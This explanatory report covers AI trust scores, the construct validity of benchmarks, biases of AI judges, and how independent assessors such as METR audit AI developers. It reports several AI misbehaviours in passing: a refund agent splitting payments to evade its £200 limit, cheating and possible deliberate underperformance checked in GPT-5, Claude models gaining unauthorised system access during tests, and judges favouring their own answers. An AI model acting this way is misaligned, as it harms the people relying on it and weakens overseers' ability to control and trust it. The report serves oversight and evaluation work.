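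Reputation covers user reviews, popularity and win rates in public comparisons. It draws on many people's experience, including uses that no tester thought of, but it reflects only what they notice and like. A shopper may give five stars to an agent that wrongly pays out £80 and one star to one that rightly refuses. Few shoppers would notice if an agent leaked card details.

Outcomes in use, such as wrong refunds and data leaks, are closest to what the shop cares about. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish them from outputs, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates, which are properties of a system in a controlled setting. Outcomes appear only after a product has been in use, so a new product has none. They are also hard to compare. An agent that handles a million requests will have more incidents than one that handles a thousand, and a shop that looks carefully for wrong refunds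 will find more of them. Even a real fall in wrong refunds might only mean that fraudsters have moved on to another shop.

Collibra's score rests mainly on documents, AgentAudit's on tests, and HCS-25 mixes tests with reputation. None of them rests mainly on outcomes.

### Three checks of construct validity

Benchmark developers often don't examine construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4 per cent gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate because the experts sometimes disagreed. When two reviewed the same paper,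 their agreement was about 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A trust score can be tested by checking whether it predicts what happens later. A rating firm could record the trust scores of 60 refund agents on the day shops bought them, then count each agent's wrong refunds per 10,000 requests over the next six months. Most AI safety benchmarks have not been tested this way. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that they rarely specify what real-world quantity a score approximates, or whether a given difference in scores means a proportional difference in risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes error-prone models that scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable ones. It also cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. The scores may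 still be useful, since models with weak results might have done worse.

Another check is convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same thing should agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure should agree less with measures of other things. Researchers usually test both with rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

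Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, mostly agreed with each other. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content or avoiding bias often agreed only weakly with others of the same kind, and some pairs were negatively correlated. That could mean that the benchmarks are bad, or that "bias" covers several different things. Either way, a buyer can't treat two bias scores as interchangeable. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did.

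The bias benchmark BBQ seems to measure reasoning ability as well as bias. One of its questions describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. A trust score that used BBQ as a fairness indicator would therefore partly measure reasoning ability. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

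Validity can also vary within a benchmark. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared five safety benchmarks on 13 open models, one category of harm at a time. Fraud scores from different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.84, slightly above the 0.81 between scores for fraud and for other harms on the same benchmark. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69. A model's rank on privacy therefore depended more on the choice of benchmark than on any aspect of privacy that the benchmarks all measured. The agreement on fraud is of limited use to the shoe shop, because those tests check whether a model will help its user deceive someone, and the shop needs to know whether the agent can be deceived.

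### Safety or general capability

A safety score may simply rise as models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined twelve capability benchmarks into one score, using the dimension along which the models differed most. They then correlated this capability score with each safety benchmark, oriented so that higher meant safer.

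| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |

A company could train a larger model, score higher on the first three benchmarks and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. The more capable models did worse on the last two benchmarks.

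Those models are long out of date, but in later work the answer also depends on the benchmark. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take unsafe actions as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other.

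Even on a single benchmark, the choice of metric can determine whether a safety score mostly follows general knowledge. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports R-Judge results for models released in 2024 and 2025. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test. The share of safe records that a model labelled correctly had a correlation of 0.16 with the same scores. A rater could use either metric as a "safety" indicator.

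### How AI judges score answers

No simple rule can mark a free-form answer, and human experts are too slow and expensive to mark thousands. Many raters therefore use an AI judge, a second language model that is given the question, the answer and a rubric, and returns a score or picks the better of two answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested an arrangement that cost about a tenth of a cent per evaluation.

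The usual way to check a judge is to count how often it agrees with people, but some agreement happens by chance. Suppose the judge and a shop employee each approve 90 per cent of the refund agent's answers. If both did so at random, they would agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

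If the two agree on 85 per cent of answers, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.17. Despite the high agreement, the judge is barely better than chance at picking out the bad answers.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges. On MT-Bench, judges with about 85 per cent agreement had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.48. Part of the gap between the two figures probably comes from ties, since the 85 per cent excludes cases that people called a tie. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The judges' rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong.

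Results in medicine look better on average. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports median agreement with experts of 83 per cent across 13 studies, and a median kappa of 0.78 across ten. But an average can hide errors that all go in the same direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges and human clinicians assessed whether 50 answers handled uncertainty properly. The stricter clinician approved 52 per cent, and each AI judge's approval rate was 14 to 32 percentage points higher. A safety score based on those judges would be too high by that clinician's standard.

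People also disagree about safety, so a judge can't be expected to agree with them perfectly. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five benchmark developers described how hard it is to get human raters to agree about safety. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that an AI judge matched the majority of three human experts on 90 per cent of 100 answers, while pairs of experts agreed on 82 per cent. This doesn't necessarily mean that the judge was better than an expert, because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes. A fourth expert would probably also have agreed with the majority more often than with any one colleague.

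### Biases of AI judges

Some judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69 per cent of the time. It was also highly consistent when it judged the same pairs again, so detecting this bias requires swapping the answers rather than repeating the test. Newer and larger judges mostly do better, but in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a comparatively strong judge still changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the answers were swapped.

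Soumik found that five judges mostly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose, and that this bias was far larger than their position bias. The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that a medical answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher in a list of eight. This doesn't prove bias, because longer medical answers may be more complete.

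Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all err on the same answers, the majority vote is still right only 80 per cent of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority votes did little to improve reliability because the judges' errors overlapped.

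The rubric also affects the score, so a published "unsafe rate" means little without it. Khan and Hadfield-Menell scored 13 models' answers to one set of prompts with the judge and rubric from each of five benchmarks. One scorer marked 97 per cent of the answers unsafe because it counted almost any reply as harmful. Another required specific harmful details and marked about 12 per cent unsafe. For 8 of the 13 models, changing the scorer shifted results more than changing the prompts.

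### When a judge scores itself

A model that grades its own answers has a conflict of interest, even if it isn't told which answers are its own. Ansari and colleagues gave 620 real questions from doctors to eight models, then had each model rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. To separate bias from quality, they compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect, so hiding them is a weak safeguard. They had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgments, so it is unclear whether a model or the other seven ranked any given answer more accurately.

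Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when models judged selections instead of written text and were not told who had made them. The two results are compatible if judges favour their own writing style, which a bare selection doesn't show. But Chae and colleagues also found that labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, no matter who had made it.

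In AgentAudit, the top-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 5, was also the judge, which Nag and colleagues list as a limitation. The medical experiment suggests that this may not have raised its score much. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked its own answers 0.65 places higher than the other judges did, but when it scored them against a rubric, as AgentAudit's judge does, it gave them slightly lower scores than the others did. Refund decisions and medical answers are different tasks, though. Scoring the AgentAudit runs again with a judge from another developer would test this directly.

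### Do different raters agree?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has experts grade AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), published the same month, put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind. It scored only the companies' written safety frameworks, on 65 criteria, and Meta's contained more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after deployment. As with Collibra and AgentAudit, the two ratings don't contradict each other because they cover different things.

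Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. In the institute's December 2025 index, the companies in fourth to seventh place were only 0.15 points apart (1.17 to 1.02). Axios reports that by July 2026, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. xAI's grade had also dropped from a D to a fail, so its fall was more than a change in rank.

Tests of AI agents also give conflicting results. Wang and colleagues ran three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models, four of which appear below. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

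| Model | Recognises safe behaviour (R-Judge) | Resists injected instructions (InjecAgent) | Avoids completing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Of the 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm and the worst on R-Judge. It is a small model and may have avoided some harmful tasks because it couldn't complete them. The benchmarks measure different behaviours, so their disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid, but a buyer can't use one in place of another. Small samples can also produce misleading patterns. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm when they compared seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across all 18.

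Raters have disagreed about companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records for longer than they have about AI systems. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, who found that correlations between different raters' ESG ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. They attributed 56 per cent of the divergence to raters measuring the same attribute differently, 38 per cent to raters including different attributes, and 6 per cent to raters weighting attributes differently. If AI ratings are similar, publishing the weights would explain little of the disagreement, and comparing how raters measure "security" or "privacy" would explain more.

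Nobody has split up the divergence between AI trust scores in this way, and the ESG percentages may not carry over. AI raters can run the same test on the same version of a system and see where their results differ, which is much harder to do with a company's labour practices. But an AI system can change between two ratings a week apart, so some apparent disagreement may come from rating different versions.

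### Optimising for the score

Once buyers use a score, vendors have a reason to raise it. They can do so by improving the product, for example by fixing a weakness that a security test found, or in ways that raise the score without improving the product. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

A vendor can write policies that nobody follows, or train a model on the test questions so that it remembers the answers. It can also publish selectively. Suppose it tests ten versions of the refund agent on 200 scripts each, and every version is right 90 per cent of the time. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 93 per cent on average. If the vendor publishes only that result, the agent will appear to make about 30 per cent fewer errors than it does. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language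 model evaluations*, cites research showing that selective reporting of commercial models' results has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena. The win rate from that leaderboard carries the largest default weight in HCS-25, so the distortion can pass into a trust score.

Some metrics are easy to exploit even without access to the questions. R-Judge's main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. Balanced accuracy would give that program 0.5, the same as random guessing. Raters can reduce gaming by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly, and by requiring vendors to disclose every version they tested. However, outsiders can't check whether secret questions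 are any good.

### Is an imperfect score better than none?

Defenders of published scores accept many of these faults but argue that buyers have to choose anyway. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare AI to a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and so discount every seller's claims. A vendor that spends money on safety then can't charge more for it. Published comparisons may also put pressure on companies. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published scores of leading AI companies' safety policies against the British government's list of best practices, and no company met more than 82 per cent of the practices. The scorers hoped the comparison would encourage a "race to the top".

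A trust score can help a buyer who would otherwise choose at random, even if the score is sometimes wrong. Suppose one refund agent errs in 1 per cent of cases and another in 5 per cent, and a trust score ranks the better one first 70 per cent of the time. By following the score, a shop can expect an error rate of 2.2 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if it chose at random. But if the shop would otherwise have run its own trial, and picked the better agent 80 per cent of the time, it could have expected 1.8 per cent. The score would also do harm if the shop found it so reassuring that it raised its £200 limit for refunds without review.

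Researchers could test whether trust scores improve buyers' choices by giving the scores to a random half of a group of shops choosing an agent, then comparing wrong refunds in the two halves a year later. To test whether scores improve products, a rating firm could publish its scores for a random half of vendors first and test all the vendors on measures outside the score. If the published half improved only on the scored indicators, those vendors would be optimising for the score.

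The existing evidence is much weaker. After the Foundation Model Transparency Index sent companies their initial scores, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 of the 100 indicators. This shows that companies respond to being scored, at least by supplying information. Yet the four companies that weakened their commitments to pause did so while outsiders were grading them on safety. They might have weakened those commitments further if they had not been graded, but there is no group of ungraded companies to compare them with.

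## How an independent assessment is carried out

Most outside raters of AI companies work from published documents and publicly available products. An assessor with the developer's cooperation can see more, such as records of real decisions or unreleased models, but the developer usually gets some control over the assessment in exchange. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of audits for the companies that build the most capable models. It notes that this kind of access mostly comes through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

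### Agreeing the claims and the scope

Suppose the vendor of the refund agent learns about the £300 refunds that the agent paid in two halves without staff approval. The vendor changes the agent and tells customers that the £200 limit now works. The shoe shop asks an assessor to check. "The limit works" is too vague to test, so the assessor and the vendor agree on a narrower claim that a single order could disprove: from 1 April to 30 June, version 4.2 of the agent never refunded more than £200 on one order without staff approval.

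Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a vendor's claims and also to evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. If the assessor checked only the claims, the vendor could pick ones it knew to be true, and nobody would ask whether the agent leaks card details.

Assessors of the most capable models can have trouble finding a claim to check. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't generally make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR, a California non-profit that evaluates such models, but wrote in a personal capacity.

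A narrow scope can mislead readers even if the assessment is sound. METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in February 2026. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not Mythos Preview, so it could not support a conclusion about all of Anthropic's models.

### Getting access

The kind of access an assessor has limits the conclusions the assessor can reach.

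| Access | What it could show about the refund agent | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | That a shopper can talk the agent into a particular improper refund | How often this happens, and which version the shopper was using |
| Deeper model access | Whether the agent's written reasoning mentions the limit before it splits a payment | Whether it behaves the same way with real shoppers |
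| Internal documents and data | Whether the logs contain a staff approval for every order refunded more than £200 | Payments missing from the logs |
| Staff interviews | Who can raise the limit, and whether staff read requests before approving them | Anything the staff don't know or won't admit |

By reading a model's reasoning, assessors can rule out explanations for its test results that they couldn't rule out from its answers alone. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about the test conditions, and the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. That added confidence is justified only if OpenAI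 answered accurately.

An assessor who sees only a document can judge whether its argument is coherent, but not whether it describes the company correctly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) state at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report and that their review was relatively lightweight.

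Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access, since some of what an assessor sees could help criminals or competitors. METR (2026) sorts the information it receives into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise material that the company can't share directly. But each of these safeguards reduces the number of people who can catch an assessor's mistake.

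### Gathering evidence and testing

The refund assessor could start by drawing a random sample of 200 orders with refunds from the logs. If the agent had exceeded its limit on 1 order in 100, the sample would have an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one such order (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If it had done so on 1 order in 1,000, the chance would be only 18 per cent. Since the assessor knows what a split payment looks like, searching the full logs for orders with several refunds totalling more than £200 would be better.

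Searches of transcripts can also miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

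Some evidence is too weak to support the conclusion drawn from it. Anthropic's February report used a survey of how its staff used AI models to help argue that the risks from automated research were low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and their lack of detail. METR's own research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which is different from finding that the conclusion was false.

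An assessor who only repeats the vendor's tests will miss the same problems the vendor missed. For example, the vendor's 500 scripts for the refund agent might not include any shopper who asks for a large refund in instalments. The assessor could write scripts in which the shopper asks for two payments at once, or for a second payment a week later. The tests also have to run on the configuration that shoppers use. If the vendor provides a test copy with stricter instructions, the assessor will measure a safer agent than the one the shop bought.

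### Corrections, conclusions and publication

The developer then reads a draft and can correct factual errors. If the vendor shows that a manager approved one of the suspicious refunds by phone, the assessor should change the count. If the vendor asks the assessor to describe the remaining cases as "minor", it is trying to influence the conclusion. Readers can better judge whether feedback corrected errors or influenced the conclusion if the assessor discloses the changes. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that they clarified some wording and improved part of their method after Anthropic's feedback, but did not change their conclusions. METR published both the original and the updated version of its review of the February report.

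Developers may also fix problems before publication. This helps shoppers, but a report that describes only the repaired agent leaves out how the vendor came to release a faulty one. The assessor should list each problem and when it was fixed.

The conclusion has to state what the evidence can't settle. If the vendor lost half of its June logs, the assessor can say that the logs for April and May contain no violations and that June is unresolved, instead of giving a simple "pass" that would hide the missing logs.

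Finally, the assessor publishes the findings if the contract allows it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues and to redact any part of it. It did neither, but when companies hold such vetoes, readers can't know whether they have blocked less favourable reviews. A right to redact is less of a problem if the assessor can disclose how the company used it. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

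### The Carnegie Mellon framework

An assessor of an ordinary business system needs a list of people to question and a standard to judge their answers against. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, provide both. Their framework, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has four parts:

- A responsibility matrix lists who should do what at each stage, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it in use.
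- An interview protocol contains questions for each group involved, including leaders, developers, users and the people whom the system affects.
- A maturity matrix is a rubric for judging both how people built the system and how well it turned out.
- A report template sets out the findings along with recommendations for improvement.

For the refund agent, the responsibility matrix would have an entry for checking whether shoppers can get around the £200 limit. The vendor's developers might tell the interviewer that the checking is the shop's job, while the shop's manager assumes the vendor does it. Testing the agent would not reveal this misunderstanding, which could lead to another failure after the vendor had fixed the first.

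Kim and colleagues call their approach "assurance" and distinguish it from auditing. In their usage, audits examine outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find out what is wrong. Assurance also examines the process, can take place at any stage, and aims to help the developer improve. Many other writers use "audit" for both. Kim and colleagues define a third party loosely, requiring only that the assessors be outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, this would include another department of the same company.

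The researchers tried the framework on two systems: one that tags business documents at a large private firm and one that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. The framework was usable in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

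Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is early. The people who designed the framework also carried out both trials, and the six experts judged it without having used it on a system. Kim and colleagues define effectiveness as a causal link between using the framework and results such as finding problems. Showing that link would require comparing the framework with other methods on the same systems. The researchers also assume, as most people in the field do, that better processes produce better outcomes, and don't try to show it.

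### AI Assurance Levels

Two assessors could follow the same steps but deserve very different amounts of confidence if one took the company's word for things the other checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference explicit. The levels describe the strength of the evidence, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

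| Level | What it requires | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examination of particular systems, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
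| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and examination of the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AAL-3 and AAL-4 need technology and organisations that don't exist yet, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to develop them. A higher level also costs more, so they would reserve the highest levels for systems that pose the greatest risks. If auditing is voluntary, companies that agree to it bear costs that their less careful competitors avoid.

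The proposal would create a lot of work for assessors, and several of its authors work for organisations that do assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. The paper names a METR review of an Anthropic risk report as one of the first AAL-1 audits, and three of its authors are at METR. These ties are a reason to want support for the levels from people who don't sell or carry out audits, though they don't make the levels wrong.

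### Why assess the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues want audits to focus mainly on the company as a whole. They worry about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, a company might control its public chatbot well but give an internal version of the same model far broader permissions. Or it might protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could copy them and run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had approved.

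Safe components can also form an unsafe system. A model may refuse to help with fraud in a single conversation but carry one out if an agent splits the job into harmless-looking steps. Conversely, good controls can keep a model with worrying tendencies from doing much harm.

The auditor would look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. From the hardware records, the auditor can detect a large training run that the company never announced. If the company can't account for its computing power, either it doesn't fully understand its own activities or it is hiding something. Knowing how the company makes decisions helps the auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence, for instance by understanding what pressures whoever wrote a safety document was under.

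The shoe shop is two steps away from the laboratory that made the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model or system. They add that an audit of the laboratory must also be combined with an assessment of how its systems behave in each high-risk setting.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

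In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. The question matters because a model that helps build its successor could shorten the time outsiders have to assess each generation. METR published its findings on 5 November.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying it received metrics on several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI sped up Anthropic's work, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

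*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it did not rerun the benchmarks on them. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or three times the earlier rate would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes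 that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Access to unreleased models changed the result. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in capability rather than a lasting change in the rate of progress. The scores of recent internal models make that explanation harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

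METR was less sure about the cause. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the figure, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. Researchers who write code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

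Readers can't check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the start and includes a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR wrote that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

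Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious argument, since publishing that information could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to boards, and in some cases regulators, and a redacted one to the public. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and he supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company. The published estimates are all above 1, so they support some acceleration. The case for a figure near 2, and especially for AI as the main cause, depends partly on evidence that the public can't see.

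METR also reviewed what Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said about the same subject. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

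The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. It also finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. METR could not have made that comparison without the private version.

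METR may see more in future under terms that Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Jurkovic and colleagues did not have this access for their October review and expect different terms for later work.

### What a usable report states

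A finding quickly loses its qualifications once other people repeat it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's result as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That summary leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3. An assessor can't prevent this, but can put the main limits next to the conclusion, where hurried readers will see them.

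Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to follow a standard structure that covers its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. For the refund agent, the essential details could fit on one page:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System version | Version 4.2 of the agent, with the exact version of the underlying model, the shop's own instructions and the £200 limit |
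| Scope | Refund requests in English on the shop's website, from 1 April to 30 June |
| Method | A search of all refund logs, 300 test conversations written by the assessor, and interviews with four staff |
| Conclusion | No order in the logs for April and May exceeded the limit without approval; June unresolved |
| Limits | Half of the June logs were missing, and the assessor could not read the agent's reasoning |
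| Exclusions | Requests by phone, protection of card details, and whether £200 is a sensible limit |
| Company's influence | The vendor corrected one factual error and redacted nothing |
| Period of validity | Until 31 December, or until anyone changes the model, the instructions or the payment tool |

Some published assessments already include several of these details. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March. It also states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

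The period of validity should list both an end date and the events that trigger a retest, such as a new underlying model. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. That requires somebody to tell the shop when the model changes, so the assessor should name the person at the vendor who is responsible for this.

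## What AI certificates attest to and how long they last

The refund agent's vendor and assessor agreed on what to check and how long the findings would stay valid. Under a certification scheme, both are fixed in advance and the same criteria apply to every applicant, so a buyer who knows the scheme can tell roughly what a certificate covers. Some schemes certify a company's procedures, and others certify a particular AI system. The certificates last from one to five years.

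### From the standard to the certificate

Three organisations are usually involved in certification. A standards body writes the requirements. A certification body, often a commercial firm, examines the applicant and issues the certificate. An accreditation body examines the certification body, watches its auditors at work, and can withdraw that body's accreditation. ISO and IEC only write the standards, so a vendor that says it is "certified by ISO" is mistaken about who examined it.

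ISO/IEC 42001 sets the requirements for organizations seeking certification of their AI management, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets those for the certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006 adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems, for example on what auditors need to know about AI. It was published in July 2025, after certification had begun. The American accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that received its own in May 2025. A buyer shown a certificate issued before July 2025 could ask whether the certifier has since adopted ISO/IEC 42006.

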